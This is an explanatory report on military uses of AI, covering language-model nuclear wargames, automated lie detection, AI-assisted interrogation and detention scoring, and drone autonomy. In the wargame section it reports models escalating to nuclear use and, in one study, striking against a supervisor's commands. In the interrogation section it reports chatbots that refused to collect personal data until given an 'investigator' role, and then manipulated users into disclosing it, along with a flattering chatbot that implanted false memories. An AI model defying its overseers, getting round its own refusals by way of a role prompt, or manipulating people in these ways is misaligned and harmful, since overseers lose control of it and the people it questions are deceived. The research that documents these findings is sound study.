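There is no good public evidence that any state can track submarines this well, and Shanahan's argument is about what would happen if one could. Mobile launchers will probably become vulnerable sooner, since satellites can photograph roads but cannot see deep into the ocean. But a defender doesn't know how well its rival can track its forces, so fear of a breakthrough could lead it to put them on higher alert or plan to launch sooner, even if the technology does not work.

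AI could also make automated retaliation more attractive. Long points out that the Soviet leadership built Perimeter partly because it lacked a clear line of succession and did not trust its generals. A future leader with the same problem might want an AI copy of their judgement to take over if they were killed. Long treats this as an extreme risk and doubts that such a copy would be faithful. Still, a government that expects to lose most of its weapons in a first strike has more reason to consider using one.

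### Language models in simulated crises

Outsiders can't test most warning and tracking software because it is secret, but they can test commercial language models. Several groups have put these models in charge of countries in simulated crises.

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had eight copies of the same model run eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. The copies chose from 27 actions, from diplomatic visits to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios, with ten runs of each combination. They scored each action by severity:

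- De-escalation: −2
- Keeping the status quo: 0
- Posturing: 4
- Non-violent escalation: 12
- Violent escalation: 28
- Nuclear escalation: 60

All five models escalated early on, and none showed statistically significant de-escalation. In the neutral scenario, which began without any attack, GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from about 10 to 26. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did so in about 0.2 percent of their actions. GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 not trained to follow instructions or behave safely, did so in about 7 percent of its actions and gave "We have it! Let's use it" as its reason for one nuclear attack.

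*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with people, which most of this research does not do. The researchers gave 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, a fictional crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulated teams in the same game, with 80 games for each set-up. Nuclear weapons were not an option. The researchers compared how often humans and models chose each of 21 actions. GPT-3.5 statistically matched the humans on 16 of them, GPT-4 on 10 and GPT-4o on 9.

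The models were more likely than people to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to use a new AI weapon for automated targeting. Simulated debates among advisers had what the researchers call a "farcical harmony". Describing the players as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference, which suggests that models may be poor at imitating a particular foreign leader.

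*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises a 2025 experiment on 12 models, including Claude 3.5 and OpenAI's o1. In the experiment, models launched nuclear strikes even against a supervisor's commands, and better reasoning did not solve the problem.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), by Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, attracted the most attention of any study. Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play, two at a time, as opposing leaders of fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement.

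The models chose from 30 actions. Payne gave each action a number, from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, with battlefield nuclear use starting at 450, but the models saw only the verbal descriptions. At least one side used a nuclear weapon in 95 percent of games. After one side made a nuclear threat or strike, the other de-escalated only 25 percent of the time. No model picked any of the eight concessions in roughly 650 choices, although models did sometimes return their forces to where they had started. Payne told Axios that the models were "sanguine about crossing the nuclear threshold" (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026).

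All-out nuclear war happened three times, and Gemini deliberately chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose severe nuclear options, and a rule that randomly made some actions more extreme, to imitate accidents, turned them into all-out war. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises Payne for writing in places as if GPT-5.2 had been willing to choose all-out war. The criticism is fair, and some of Payne's footnotes contradict the main text on this point. Accidents occurred in 86 percent of the games, so they may also have contributed to the 95 percent figure.

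GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Payne acknowledges that the deadline games also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference.

### Is the problem the model or the game?

According to *AI goes nuclear* (2026), Edward Geist of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, objected that Payne's simulator seemed to reward escalation strongly. The published rules support this. The side that takes the more extreme action gains territory, and a large enough lead wins outright. The most serious nuclear threats count for much less until somebody has used a nuclear weapon. In one scenario, the instructions tell both players that whoever strikes first will probably survive and that hesitation means annihilation, so a human player who took them seriously might well launch too.

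A related objection is that the paper's Cold War setting primed the models to behave as they did. Payne replies that the models behaved very differently from one another in the same setting, and kept their distinctive styles whichever side they played. When GPT-5.2 played itself in a crisis over alliances, the game ran for 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling. The rules alone therefore do not force a nuclear war, but the overall rate of nuclear use might still be much lower under different rules.

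League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, got a different result when they changed the rules. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, they let AI players set their own goals and describe their moves freely. The players found ways out of the crisis, even after one side received extra nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, nuclear strikes followed. They ran each version only a few times and say they can't separate the effect of goals from that of free-form moves. They also cite a rival explanation from Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who blame training texts that contain far more about coercion than about backing down.

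*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent test, used a questionnaire rather than rerunning Payne's game. The researchers work at CSIS and Scale AI, a company that has also worked on military decision software. They gave eight models 151 scenarios with real countries in the leading role, asked each version of each question five times, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 crisis scenarios, the models chose among no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons.

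Each model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of its crisis answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were much more common. Threats and use together ranged from 8 percent of answers for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 percent for the Chinese model GLM.

GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so the contrast with Payne is hard to attribute to newer models. Some of the gap arises because a game offers many chances to use a nuclear weapon and a questionnaire offers only one. But even a 2 percent chance on each turn would lead to nuclear use in only about 28 percent of 16-turn games, roughly the average length in Payne's study, and GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 64 percent of its games. Most of the difference therefore probably comes from the scenarios, the rules and the way rivals provoke each other over many turns.

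### From a game to a president's adviser

Payne agrees that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions and calls the scenarios deliberately artificial. The case for the research is that armed forces already use AI for analysis and decision support, so they need to know how it reasons about escalation. Payne also concedes that 21 games are too few for firm statistics and that newer models would soon replace the ones tested. Rivera and colleagues describe their study as a proof of concept.

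They respond to the complaint about artificial instructions by admitting that the wording of their prompts probably affected the results, but they expect real military users to give models goals and historical background too. This somewhat weakens Geist's objection. If telling a cautious model to win a dispute is enough to make it recommend nuclear strikes, a staff officer could give that instruction without meaning any harm. The game would then be quite good evidence of a way to misuse the model, even if it is poor evidence about the model's character.

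The models' inconsistency is the finding that applies most directly to real advice. In the study by Jensen and colleagues, all five answers to the same crisis question agreed only 43 percent of the time. For 24 percent of questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An adviser who asked once would see one confident answer and not know that the next might contradict it. Asking repeatedly would expose this but, as League and Dawson point out, would not expose a bias that every run shares. Users would therefore also need to compare answers from different models and human experts.

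The models' answers also depended on which country they were advising. On average, models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues caution against calling this bias, since the two countries have different nuclear policies. Still, testing models only as advisers to the United States would provide little information about the advice another government might get.

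The models made no concessions in Payne's games, which would be alarming in an adviser because a leader in a crisis most needs to hear about ways out. The questionnaire results are more reassuring. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose no escalation in 58 percent of its crisis answers, and in a small follow-up on arms control, every model that rejected both listed options suggested conditional cooperation. So the models can propose compromise, and Payne's result may partly reflect a game in which players who compromise lose.

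None of these experiments measured how leaders respond to a model's advice. A president might ignore a reckless suggestion, or might be swayed by it because the explanation was fluent and only six minutes remained to decide. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with the models' answers, and the models they tested lacked the documents, tools and special instructions that a military version would have. A more useful experiment would give experienced officials the same crisis with and without an AI adviser, include some deliberately wrong advice, and record how often the officials notice it.

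## How is AI used to question and detain prisoners, and does it work?

Much less is public about AI in interrogation and detention than about AI in nuclear warning or drones. In the Lieber Institute's *Artificial Intelligence in Military Detention*, Jelena Pejic, a former legal adviser to the International Committee of the Red Cross, found hardly any public record of armed forces using AI on prisoners. The exception is biometrics, which identifies people by their fingerprints, eyes or faces.

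Pejic thinks the main reason is a lack of interest. Military planners often treat detention as an afterthought to targeting, and companies can earn much more from weapons. But secrecy could also explain the gap in the record, because intelligence services rarely publish how they question people. The lack of published information is therefore weak evidence that interrogators don't use AI. Most of the available measurements come from soldiers in training and paid volunteers, who had much less to fear from their questioners than a prisoner does.

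### Biometric records

During the war in Afghanistan, coalition forces collected fingerprints, iris scans and photographs from almost nine million people. The US military enrolled about two million more in Iraq. Recognition software turns a print or a face into a set of numbers and looks for close matches among stored records. Pejic describes how soldiers used this software to check detainees against watchlists and link them to evidence of insurgent activity, which helped commanders decide whom to hold or release. Israel has used facial recognition in the occupied Palestinian territories to identify suspects for arrest.

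A watchlist match can show who somebody is, but not that they are dangerous. If an informer put the wrong person on the list, even accurate software will flag that person.

Biometrics can also protect prisoners. The Geneva Conventions require states to register captives and pass their details to the ICRC's tracing agency so that families can learn where they are, and fast, accurate identification makes this easier. But the records outlast their original purpose. After the Taliban took over Afghanistan in 2021, they gained control of American-built databases and devices, and reports soon emerged that they were using them to find former members of the security forces and detain or execute them.

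### Practice interrogations

The clearest documented use of AI in American interrogation work is in training. In February 2026, intelligence units practised questioning people at Camp Bullis in Texas. *Intel experts field AI tools in new training exercise* (Yastrzab, 2026) reports that the training team used AI to write nearly 1,700 roles in two weeks. Another system translated interrogations with a delay of about half a second, so an observer could follow a conversation in a foreign language.

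Yastrzab's article is a military news release, and it doesn't say whether the trainees improved or how accurate the translations were. The translation tool matters more for prisoners, because an army could use it unchanged in a real interrogation. A mistranslated answer might contradict an earlier one, and the interrogator could then mistake a software error for a lie.

### Lie detectors in development

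A polygraph records signs of stress such as sweating, breathing and blood pressure while an examiner asks questions. In 2008 JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, reviewed this and newer methods. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Quest for Truth*, they concluded that the polygraph can tell lies from truth at a rate well above chance when the questions concern a specific incident, but that it is not useful for screening people in general. They called voice stress analysis "useless".

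More recent projects give software a larger part of the examiner's job. AVATAR, developed at the University of Arizona, is a kiosk with an animated interviewer that asks questions while cameras, microphones and eye trackers record the answers. According to the university, the software compares each person with their own baseline so that it does not flag people merely for being nervous. It then gives an officer a risk score, according to *From Lab to Field* by Jay Nunamaker, who led the project. Nunamaker designed AVATAR for border crossings and tested it twice in the field in the United States. The Pentagon was among its funders, according to Arizona Sonora News. There is no public evidence that anyone has used it on prisoners.

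The Pentagon has also tested EyeDetect, a commercial system that turns pupil size and eye movements into a credibility score. Trials on Defense Intelligence Agency personnel gave mixed results, so the Pentagon commissioned its own algorithm, according to Biometric Update's *Eye-movement deception detection studied as part of Pentagon’s vetting modernization*. As of 2025, no directive authorised using such scores as evidence in security clearance decisions.

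The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which is behind that work, is also revising its polygraph interviews. *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?* (Sternstein, 2026) reports that slides and earlier statements indicated that, as of July 2026, the Pentagon was preparing AI tools to judge trustworthiness from text, voices and faces. In a statement Sternstein reported in October, the agency said its active research for the "Modernizing Polygraph" effort did not include generative AI, large language models, or analysis of facial expressions or voices. The agency did not address other models in the slides, which look for "deceptive speech" patterns in what people say and write.

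Later that month, researchers from the agency and its polygraph centre co-wrote a study of this kind of pattern-finding, *Leveraging natural language processing, machine learning, and a knowledge-grounded language model* (Miller, Chu and colleagues, 2026). One of the systems they tested uses a language model. The study doesn't contradict the agency's statement, which covered a single programme, but it makes the statement a poor guide to the Pentagon's wider research.

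All of this work concerns employees, recruits or travellers. *Detecting Deception in the Wilderness* (Ahmad, 2021), a master's thesis by a Marine Corps captain, proposes a system for prisoners of war, in which software would help a human interviewer detect lies. The thesis doesn't represent Pentagon policy.

### Language models as interrogators

A language model could read a prisoner's file, suggest questions and point out contradictions between several people's accounts. It could also conduct the interview itself. *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence for Human Intelligence Operations*, a thesis from the US Naval Postgraduate School, recommends using AI to help officers who gather information from people, not to replace them. No public evidence shows a state using a language model to question a real prisoner.

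The best-reported related project is Israeli. In March 2025, a joint investigation by The Guardian (*Israeli military creating ChatGPT-like tool using vast collection of Palestinian surveillance data*) and +972 Magazine (*Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*) reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, had trained a language model on a vast collection of intercepted Palestinian phone calls and text messages. According to The Jerusalem Post, the aim was a chatbot that could answer questions about the people under surveillance. +972 Magazine said the tool could speed up incrimination and arrest.

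Other newspapers repeated the story, but they all relied on the same investigation, so they don't independently confirm it. The story does have some public support. A former military intelligence technologist described overseeing the project in a public talk, according to the Guardian article reprinted in the Irish Examiner. The Israeli military declined to answer The Guardian's questions. The talk makes it fairly safe to believe that the project existed, but its effect on arrests is still a prediction.

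An officer would ask this chatbot about a person, so it analyses surveillance rather than questioning prisoners itself. Interrogators could still base accusations on its answers. If the model misread slang or a joke in a phone call, a prisoner might have to disprove an accusation based on something they never meant.

### How accurate is automated lie detection?

Detecting lies is difficult because no known signal appears only when people lie. The psychologist Ewout Meijer told The Intercept (2023) that a measured emotion could mean someone is lying, or that they are telling the truth and fear nobody will believe them. EyeDetect's maker replied that a correlation between bodily changes and lying is enough to distinguish liars from truthful people. That is right in principle, but how well it works depends on how strong the correlation is and whether it holds for frightened people in custody.

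The largest review covers software meant to detect lies from words alone. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) combined results from 3,653 models on 97 datasets. On average, the models were right 74.4 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Unaided people do little better than guessing, but trained people who score statements by hand using older methods are as accurate as the models.

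Several of their findings suggest that interrogators should expect worse:

- Only 12 percent of the research reports used statements whose truth the researchers could fully verify.
- About 42 percent of the reports dealt with fake reviews, and 82 percent used English datasets.
- Only 24 percent of the models faced a separate dataset. Doing so cut predicted accuracy by about 5 percentage points on average, and earlier studies found that accuracy could fall to chance when the topic changed.
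- Predicted accuracy was about 62 percent for in-person experiments, though with a wide margin of error, against about 80 percent for online ones.

Large language models did slightly worse than simple statistical methods. This is weak evidence about the best models of late 2026, because the review's search for studies was done in March 2025 and researchers had mostly just prompted the models instead of training them for the task. But very different methods all reach 70 to 75 percent, which suggests that the limit lies largely in the evidence. Words may not contain enough information about whether a stranger is lying. Wrong labels in the data could also make some detectors look worse than they are. Loconte and colleagues partly concede this when they call label quality the field's "elephant in the room".

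Adding video and sound has not solved the problem. *DeceptionX* (2026) describes a model that was right 70 percent of the time on one dataset, but in its developers' tests on datasets it had not trained on, it averaged only 57 percent. Some studies are too small to be reliable. *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions* criticises one that reported high accuracy from four participants.

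The study by Miller and colleagues comes closest to a military interrogation. In a 2019 exercise, 76 soldiers in basic training worked in teams to defuse simulated bombs. Thirty had secret orders to sabotage their team and lie about it. A computer-generated interviewer asked everyone the same eight open questions, such as whom they most suspected. The researchers had a language model write 1,000 invented interviews and trained four conventional classifiers on 700 of them. The best classifier was right on 93 percent of the other 300 invented interviews but only 43 percent of the real ones.

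A fifth system, a language model given research on deception, did best on the soldiers, judging 49 percent of them correctly. It flagged 21 of the 30 liars, but also 30 of the 46 soldiers who told the truth. Calling everyone truthful would have been right 61 percent of the time. The sample is small, and models trained on real interviews might do better. But armies have few interrogations in which they know for certain who lied, so they will be tempted to use invented data as well.

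General-purpose chatbots can be much better at recognising lies than truths, or the reverse. Markowitz and Levine (2025), in *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, ran 12 studies with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the model's best accuracy was 57.7 percent. In one study it recognised 85.8 percent of lies but only 19.5 percent of truths because it called most statements lies, MSUToday (2025) reports. *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026) found that telling a model to act as an FBI agent instead of an undergraduate made no meaningful difference. *Reasoning Isn’t Enough* (2025) found that two newer models, OpenAI's o4-mini and DeepSeek's R1, did well on truths but badly on lies. An interrogator who switched models could therefore get a different verdict on the same prisoner.

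### One thousand detainees

Nunamaker has said that automated methods can detect deception with success rates of 80 percent, compared with 54 percent for people (City University of Hong Kong's *Deception detection* (2011)). If an army screened 1,000 detainees, of whom 100 were lying, a detector that was right 80 percent of the time about both liars and truth-tellers would correctly flag 80 liars and wrongly flag 180 truthful detainees.

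- Liars flagged: 100 × 0.80 = 80
- Truthful people flagged: 900 × 0.20 = 180
- Total flagged: 260, of whom 180, or 69 percent, told the truth

Most of the people the detector flags are telling the truth, because few of the 1,000 are lying. Most nuclear alarms are false for the same reason, since real attacks are rare. The detector also wrongly labels 20 liars as truthful. The table applies measured results to the same 1,000 people, and its second and third rows assume equal accuracy on lies and truths.

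| Detector | Liars flagged, out of 100 | Truthful people flagged, out of 900 | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 percent accurate | 80 | 180 | 31% |
| Average text model (Loconte and colleagues) | 74 | 230 | 24% |
| Video and sound, unfamiliar data (*DeceptionX*) | 57 | 387 | 13% |
| Gemini in its lie-prone study (MSUToday) | 86 | 725 | 11% |
| Best system on soldiers (Miller and colleagues) | 70 | 587 | 11% |

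Picking detainees at random would be right 10 percent of the time, so the systems in the last two rows add almost nothing.

Prisoners have strong reasons to lie, so the share of liars may be higher than 10 percent. If half of the 1,000 were lying, the 80 percent detector would flag 400 liars and 100 truthful people. That ratio is much better, but an interrogator would rarely know whether the share of liars was closer to 10 or 50 percent. Flagging a truthful person does little harm if it leads to one more question, but a great deal if it leads to months of extra detention.

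People may also give an algorithm's verdict too much weight. In *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, participants judged whether statements were true, and some could ask for the verdict of an algorithm that was right 67 percent of the time. Without the algorithm, participants accused others of lying 19 percent of the time. Among those who asked for the verdict, a "lie" verdict led to an accusation 85 percent of the time, compared with only 40 percent when the researchers showed the verdict to everyone. People who chose to ask may have been more suspicious or more trusting of software from the start. Interrogators who seek out a machine's opinion are probably more like them.

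### What people tell a machine

Software might get more information out of people even if it can't tell whether the information is true. Researchers at the Institute for Creative Technologies, a Pentagon-sponsored centre at the University of Southern California, found people more willing to reveal sensitive information to a virtual human than to a real person (USC ICT (2023)). The announcement gives no numbers or study design, so the finding is weak evidence.

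*Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence from a randomised trial. In the trial, 502 people each chatted with one of 12 chatbots, which combined three language models with four sets of instructions. One set was ordinary. Another told the chatbot to ask openly for personal details, and a third told it to give useful help before asking. The fourth added empathy, reassurance and short stories about other people's experiences. The models refused to collect personal data when the researchers asked directly, but complied once given a role such as "investigator" or "detective".

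More than 90 percent of the people who used the three prying chatbots disclosed personal information, compared with 24 percent of those offered a form instead. The open chatbot and the helpful one collected the most, but people found them intrusive and often gave them false details. The researchers confirmed that 40 participants had given false details; 33 of them had used one of those two chatbots and 4 had used the empathetic one. The empathetic chatbot collected less, but people saw it as the least risky of the three and trusted it about as much as the ordinary one.

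The participants were paid volunteers chatting about subjects of their choice, and they most often revealed their age, hobbies and country. A soldier who knows that the questioner serves the enemy has good reason to be more careful. But a prisoner who has been alone for weeks may badly want a sympathetic listener. No published trial has settled which effect is stronger, and it would be hard to run one ethically.

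### False memories

A questioner can also change what a person remembers. Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues showed 200 people a silent video of an armed robbery and divided them into four groups (*Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, 2024). One group had no interview. The other three answered 25 questions, five of them misleading, from a survey, a scripted chatbot or a chatbot that ran on a language model. One misleading question mentioned the robbers' car, although they had arrived on foot. The researchers told the language-model chatbot to agree with people's answers and elaborate on them.

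Everyone then took a memory test. The figures are the share of the five misleading details that people wrongly remembered.

| Group | Straight afterwards | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| No interview | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Chatbot with a fixed script | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot with a language model | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The two chatbots asked the same questions, so the difference between their results fairly measures the effect of the flattering replies. The researchers designed the flattering chatbot to mislead people, so the study can't show that a careful one would. But real interrogators often start with a theory, and a model given their notes could turn it into leading questions. Some language models also tend to tell people what they want to hear, which is roughly what Chan and colleagues instructed theirs to do.

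Lie detection also can't catch false memories. A prisoner who sincerely remembers a car that never existed isn't lying, so even a perfect lie detector would classify the statement as honest. Only outside evidence, such as the video, would expose the error.

### The law on questioning

Under article 17 of the Third Geneva Convention, prisoners of war are required to give only their name, rank, date of birth and service number, or equivalent information. Interrogators may ask about anything else, but must use a language the prisoner understands. They may not use torture or "any other form of coercion" to get an answer, and they may not threaten, insult or disadvantage a prisoner who refuses. Article 31 of the Fourth Convention protects civilians in enemy hands against physical or moral coercion, especially to obtain information from them or from others. In civil wars, article 3 of all four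 Conventions bans torture, cruelty and humiliating treatment, but does not repeat article 17's detailed rules.

The UN Convention against Torture defines torture as the intentional infliction of severe physical or mental suffering, by or with the consent of an official, for purposes such as obtaining information. It allows no exception for war or any other emergency.

American interrogators must also follow the US Army Field Manual on human intelligence collection, which lists the approaches they may use. Congress extended the manual's limits to other US agencies in 2015. The manual permits psychological techniques, including some bluffing, but bans violence, threats and a list of specific abuses. In doubtful cases, it suggests that interrogators ask whether they would consider the treatment abuse if an enemy did the same to an American soldier.

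The Méndez Principles of 2021, named after a former UN investigator on torture, go further. Under these non-binding principles, interviewers should build rapport, keep an open mind, avoid manipulation and record what happens.

Pejic describes a dispute over whether identifying prisoners through compulsory fingerprints or DNA samples violates article 17. Some experts think it does, while the legal scholar Marten Zwanenburg considers it lawful if soldiers take the prints or samples humanely and not as a punishment. American and Norwegian military manuals allow soldiers to record the biometric data of prisoners of war.

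### Deception and pressure by a machine

These rules apply whatever tool a state uses. Terry Hackett and Alexis Comninos of the ICRC argue that the law binds humans and the states or armed groups they represent, even when they act on an AI recommendation (Hackett and Comninos). It is therefore reasonable to treat a chatbot's threat to a prisoner as coming from the detaining state.

The rules on deception are less clear. Article 17 does not forbid lying to a prisoner. The Army manual allows interrogators to pretend to know more than they do and, with a senior officer's approval, to pretend to represent another country. By analogy, a chatbot that posed as a human officer would probably not break article 17, though it would be hard to reconcile with the Méndez Principles.

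AI could make old interrogation bluffs far more convincing. For example, an interrogator might play a recording of a commander's cloned voice announcing surrender. A fabricated video of the prisoner's daughter in a cell would be different, because it would be a threat to harm someone the prisoner loves. That would be unlawful coercion and could amount to mental torture, even if the daughter were safe.

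A lie detector can pressure people into admissions even if it doesn't measure anything useful. When polygraph examiners told job applicants that a chart showed an anomaly, some volunteered minor security breaches or old drug use, according to a commentary in Defense One (2025). An applicant can leave, but a prisoner can't, and may reasonably believe that failing the test means worse treatment. An interrogator who encouraged that belief would be making a threat. Because interrogators can use even an inaccurate detector to apply pressure, they have a reason to keep using it, which makes it more dangerous.

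A chatbot could also wear prisoners down by repeating the same questions for 20 hours. Because an interrogator's fatigue would no longer limit the length of questioning, rules would have to limit the total time a prisoner could be questioned each day.

The law is hardest to apply when a model makes a threat that nobody ordered. The definition of torture requires intent, so the threat might not count as torture. The ban on coercion in article 17 does not mention intent, so the state would probably still have violated it. A commander who had seen the model make threats in testing and used it anyway would have a particularly weak defence.

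### The case for AI in the interview room

There is a serious humanitarian argument for some of these tools. The review *HUMINT* (2026) reports that interviews based on rapport tend to produce more verifiable information than accusation and pressure, partly because people become less defensive and less suggestible. A machine does not get angry, lose friends in battle or want revenge. If interrogators could get more from a patient conversation, they would have less reason to coerce anyone. Zhan and colleagues' findings on empathetic chatbots offer some indirect support.

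But the chatbot in that trial worked by hiding its purpose. Prisoners have the right to withhold almost all information, and software that makes them forget this would weaken that protection even without threats. It would be less cruel than coercion, which matters a great deal, but it wouldn't be the open interview that the Méndez Principles recommend. Cheap automated interviews could also lead an army to question far more people and detain them longer while doing so.

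The case for using AI to keep records of interrogations is stronger. Software can transcribe and translate every session, which would let a lawyer or inspector search for threats, leading questions or a prisoner's request for a doctor. It could also keep the original words beside the translation so that a second linguist could check a disputed answer. *HUMINT* finds AI suitable for transcription, training and searching across languages, but not for deciding who is telling the truth. An abusive interrogator could still switch off the recorder, so the records help most when someone independent controls them and treats missing sessions as a warning sign.

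### Risk scores and internment

Internment means holding someone for security reasons without a criminal charge. A state can generally hold captured enemy soldiers until active hostilities end, so it has little need to assess how dangerous each one is. But under the Fourth Geneva Convention, it may intern civilians on its own territory only if its security makes this "absolutely necessary", and in occupied territory only for "imperative reasons of security". Interned civilians can challenge the decision, and a court or board must review it periodically.

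An algorithm could combine a person's contacts, movements, social media and intelligence reports into a score for the threat they pose. Some civilian courts already use such tools for bail and parole. Pejic knows of no publicly confirmed case in which an algorithm alone decided whether to detain someone in war, and doubts that the civilian tools would transfer well. Those tools rely on information such as previous convictions, which an army usually lacks for people in a war zone. The army would have to use intelligence reports and behaviour instead, and these may be much less reliable.

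The law requires an individual decision about each detainee, but a score mostly reflects how people with similar data behaved. Hackett and Comninos accept that such a score may inform the decision, but insist a human must make it. They also describe a double "black box", in which the detaining authority may not understand why the model gave a high score and may keep part of the evidence secret from the detainee. Someone who learns only that they are high-risk has nothing specific to dispute. Hackett and Comninos therefore think systems that can't give meaningful reasons are unlikely to comply with the law.

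Scores could also lead to indirect coercion. If a model treated a refusal to answer questions as a sign of danger, detainees who stayed silent would be held longer. For a civilian, that could amount to the pressure that article 31 forbids, even if no interrogator made a threat. A legal review would need to check whether the model uses silence, or something closely related to it, as an input.

Hackett and Comninos want legal reviews before an army first uses such a system, and again whenever it uses the system for a new purpose, in a new place or in a new type of conflict. They also suggest "shadow testing", in which the software runs during real operations but decision-makers don't see its output. Experts can later compare its recommendations with what happened, without having put any detainee at risk. This would work reasonably well for people the authorities released, but nobody can observe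 what would have happened if those they interned had gone free. The interned people probably have the highest scores, so the test would be least informative about the detainees for whom a mistake matters most.

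## How autonomous are armed drones today?

Most armed drones still need a person to choose what they hit. Many can now fly the last stretch to a target by themselves, and a smaller, unknown number can also choose the target. Far more is public about drones than about interrogation software, because both armies in Ukraine film their strikes and examine each other's wreckage. But much of the evidence comes from governments at war and companies that sell drones, so the details may be unreliable.

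### Finding the way and the target

Drones normally navigate by satellite signals, which an enemy can jam or fake. A drone that loses them can estimate its position from its speed and heading, but small errors build up. If the estimated speed is wrong by one metre per second, the position will be wrong by 600 metres after ten minutes.

Terrain matching corrects errors in a drone's estimated position. A camera films the ground, and software compares roads, rivers and other landmarks with satellite images stored on board. The best match shows where the drone is. Ukraine's defence ministry describes this method for drones that fly more than 50 kilometres behind the front (Ukrainska Pravda, *Ukraine's defence ministry explains how AI-enabled drones are disrupting Russian logistics*, 2026). The method presumably works less well over snow or large, featureless fields, but the ministry doesn't publish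 error rates.

Near the target, a trained classifier searches the video for objects such as tanks or radars. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Smart weapons* describes Avengers Labs, a platform that trains such models on 5 million labelled battlefield frames. The ministry says the platform detects 70 percent of the enemy equipment in streamed video and takes 2.2 seconds to find each item. Those figures are for a central video system, and the small chip on a drone may do worse. The ministry doesn't say how often the software mistakes a civilian lorry for a military one, which matters most if nobody checks the result before the drone attacks.

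Sources disagree about how far away drones can recognise targets. CSIS reports that the average range in combat rose from 300 metres to one kilometre, and to two kilometres in good conditions. But a Ukrainian manufacturer said in May 2025 that the cameras on small attack drones could not recognise targets even at 500 metres, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025). Better cameras on larger drones and optimistic estimates from interviewees could each explain part of the gap.

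Armies also try to fool the software that identifies targets. Ukraine's ministry says its software tells real vehicles from decoys by their shape, surface texture and heat. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* shows that Russian crews have responded by painting zebra-like stripes on their vehicles. Nobody has published a test of whether the stripes work.

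### Lock, dive and coordination

Once a person or a classifier has marked a target, tracking software stores the target's appearance and searches for the same pattern in each new video frame. This is easier than recognition because the software doesn't need to identify the object. A pilot can draw a box around a bunker entrance that no classifier was trained to recognize, and the tracker will follow it.

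Terminal guidance then steers the drone. If the direction to a target stays constant while the distance shrinks, the drone and target will collide, so the software keeps correcting the flight path to hold that direction steady. The drone needs no radio link for this, but the tracker can switch to the wrong object. The Institute for the Study of War describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 locked on to an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris.

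Coordination between drones is the least developed step. Drones working as a group have to divide up targets and avoid collisions, but jamming can cut the radio links between them as well as the link to a pilot. One Russian design apparently works around this partly by giving the drones wings of different colours so that they can recognise each other by sight.

According to a Wall Street Journal account cited by Firstpost, three Ukrainian drones flew to a Russian position at night in 2025 and determined among themselves when to strike. This is coordination, whereas drones that only fly in a group may not be coordinating at all. But choosing when to attack a known position is a much narrower task than finding a target.

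### What is left for people to do

People still plan the mission, choose the area, prepare the explosive and launch the drone. The table shows who or what usually does the remaining steps. The Molniya, in the last row, is a cheap Russian attack drone that looks like a model aeroplane. Ukrainian investigators are the main source for how its AI version works.

| Drone | Flight to the area | Choice of target | Final dive |
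|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary piloted drone | Pilot | Pilot | Pilot |
| Piloted drone with terminal guidance | Pilot | Pilot | Software |
| Ukrainian mid-range drone with AI | Pilot, then software | Official accounts conflict | Software |
| Molniya with on-board AI | Software | Software, near a place people chose | Software |

The second row is the common form of AI on the battlefield.

### Why jamming drives autonomy

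Armies badly want on-board guidance because drones can miss their targets when they lose their radio link. Suppose, hypothetically, that 60 of every 100 flights lose their link and miss, and half of the other 40 hit. Only 20 of the 100 flights would then hit.

- Pilot only: 40 × 1/2 = 20 hits, or 20 percent
- On-board guidance that also hits with half of the lost-link flights: 20 + (60 × 1/2) = 50 hits, or 50 percent

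The number of drones needed for each hit falls from five to two, with no improvement in the pilots or the explosives.

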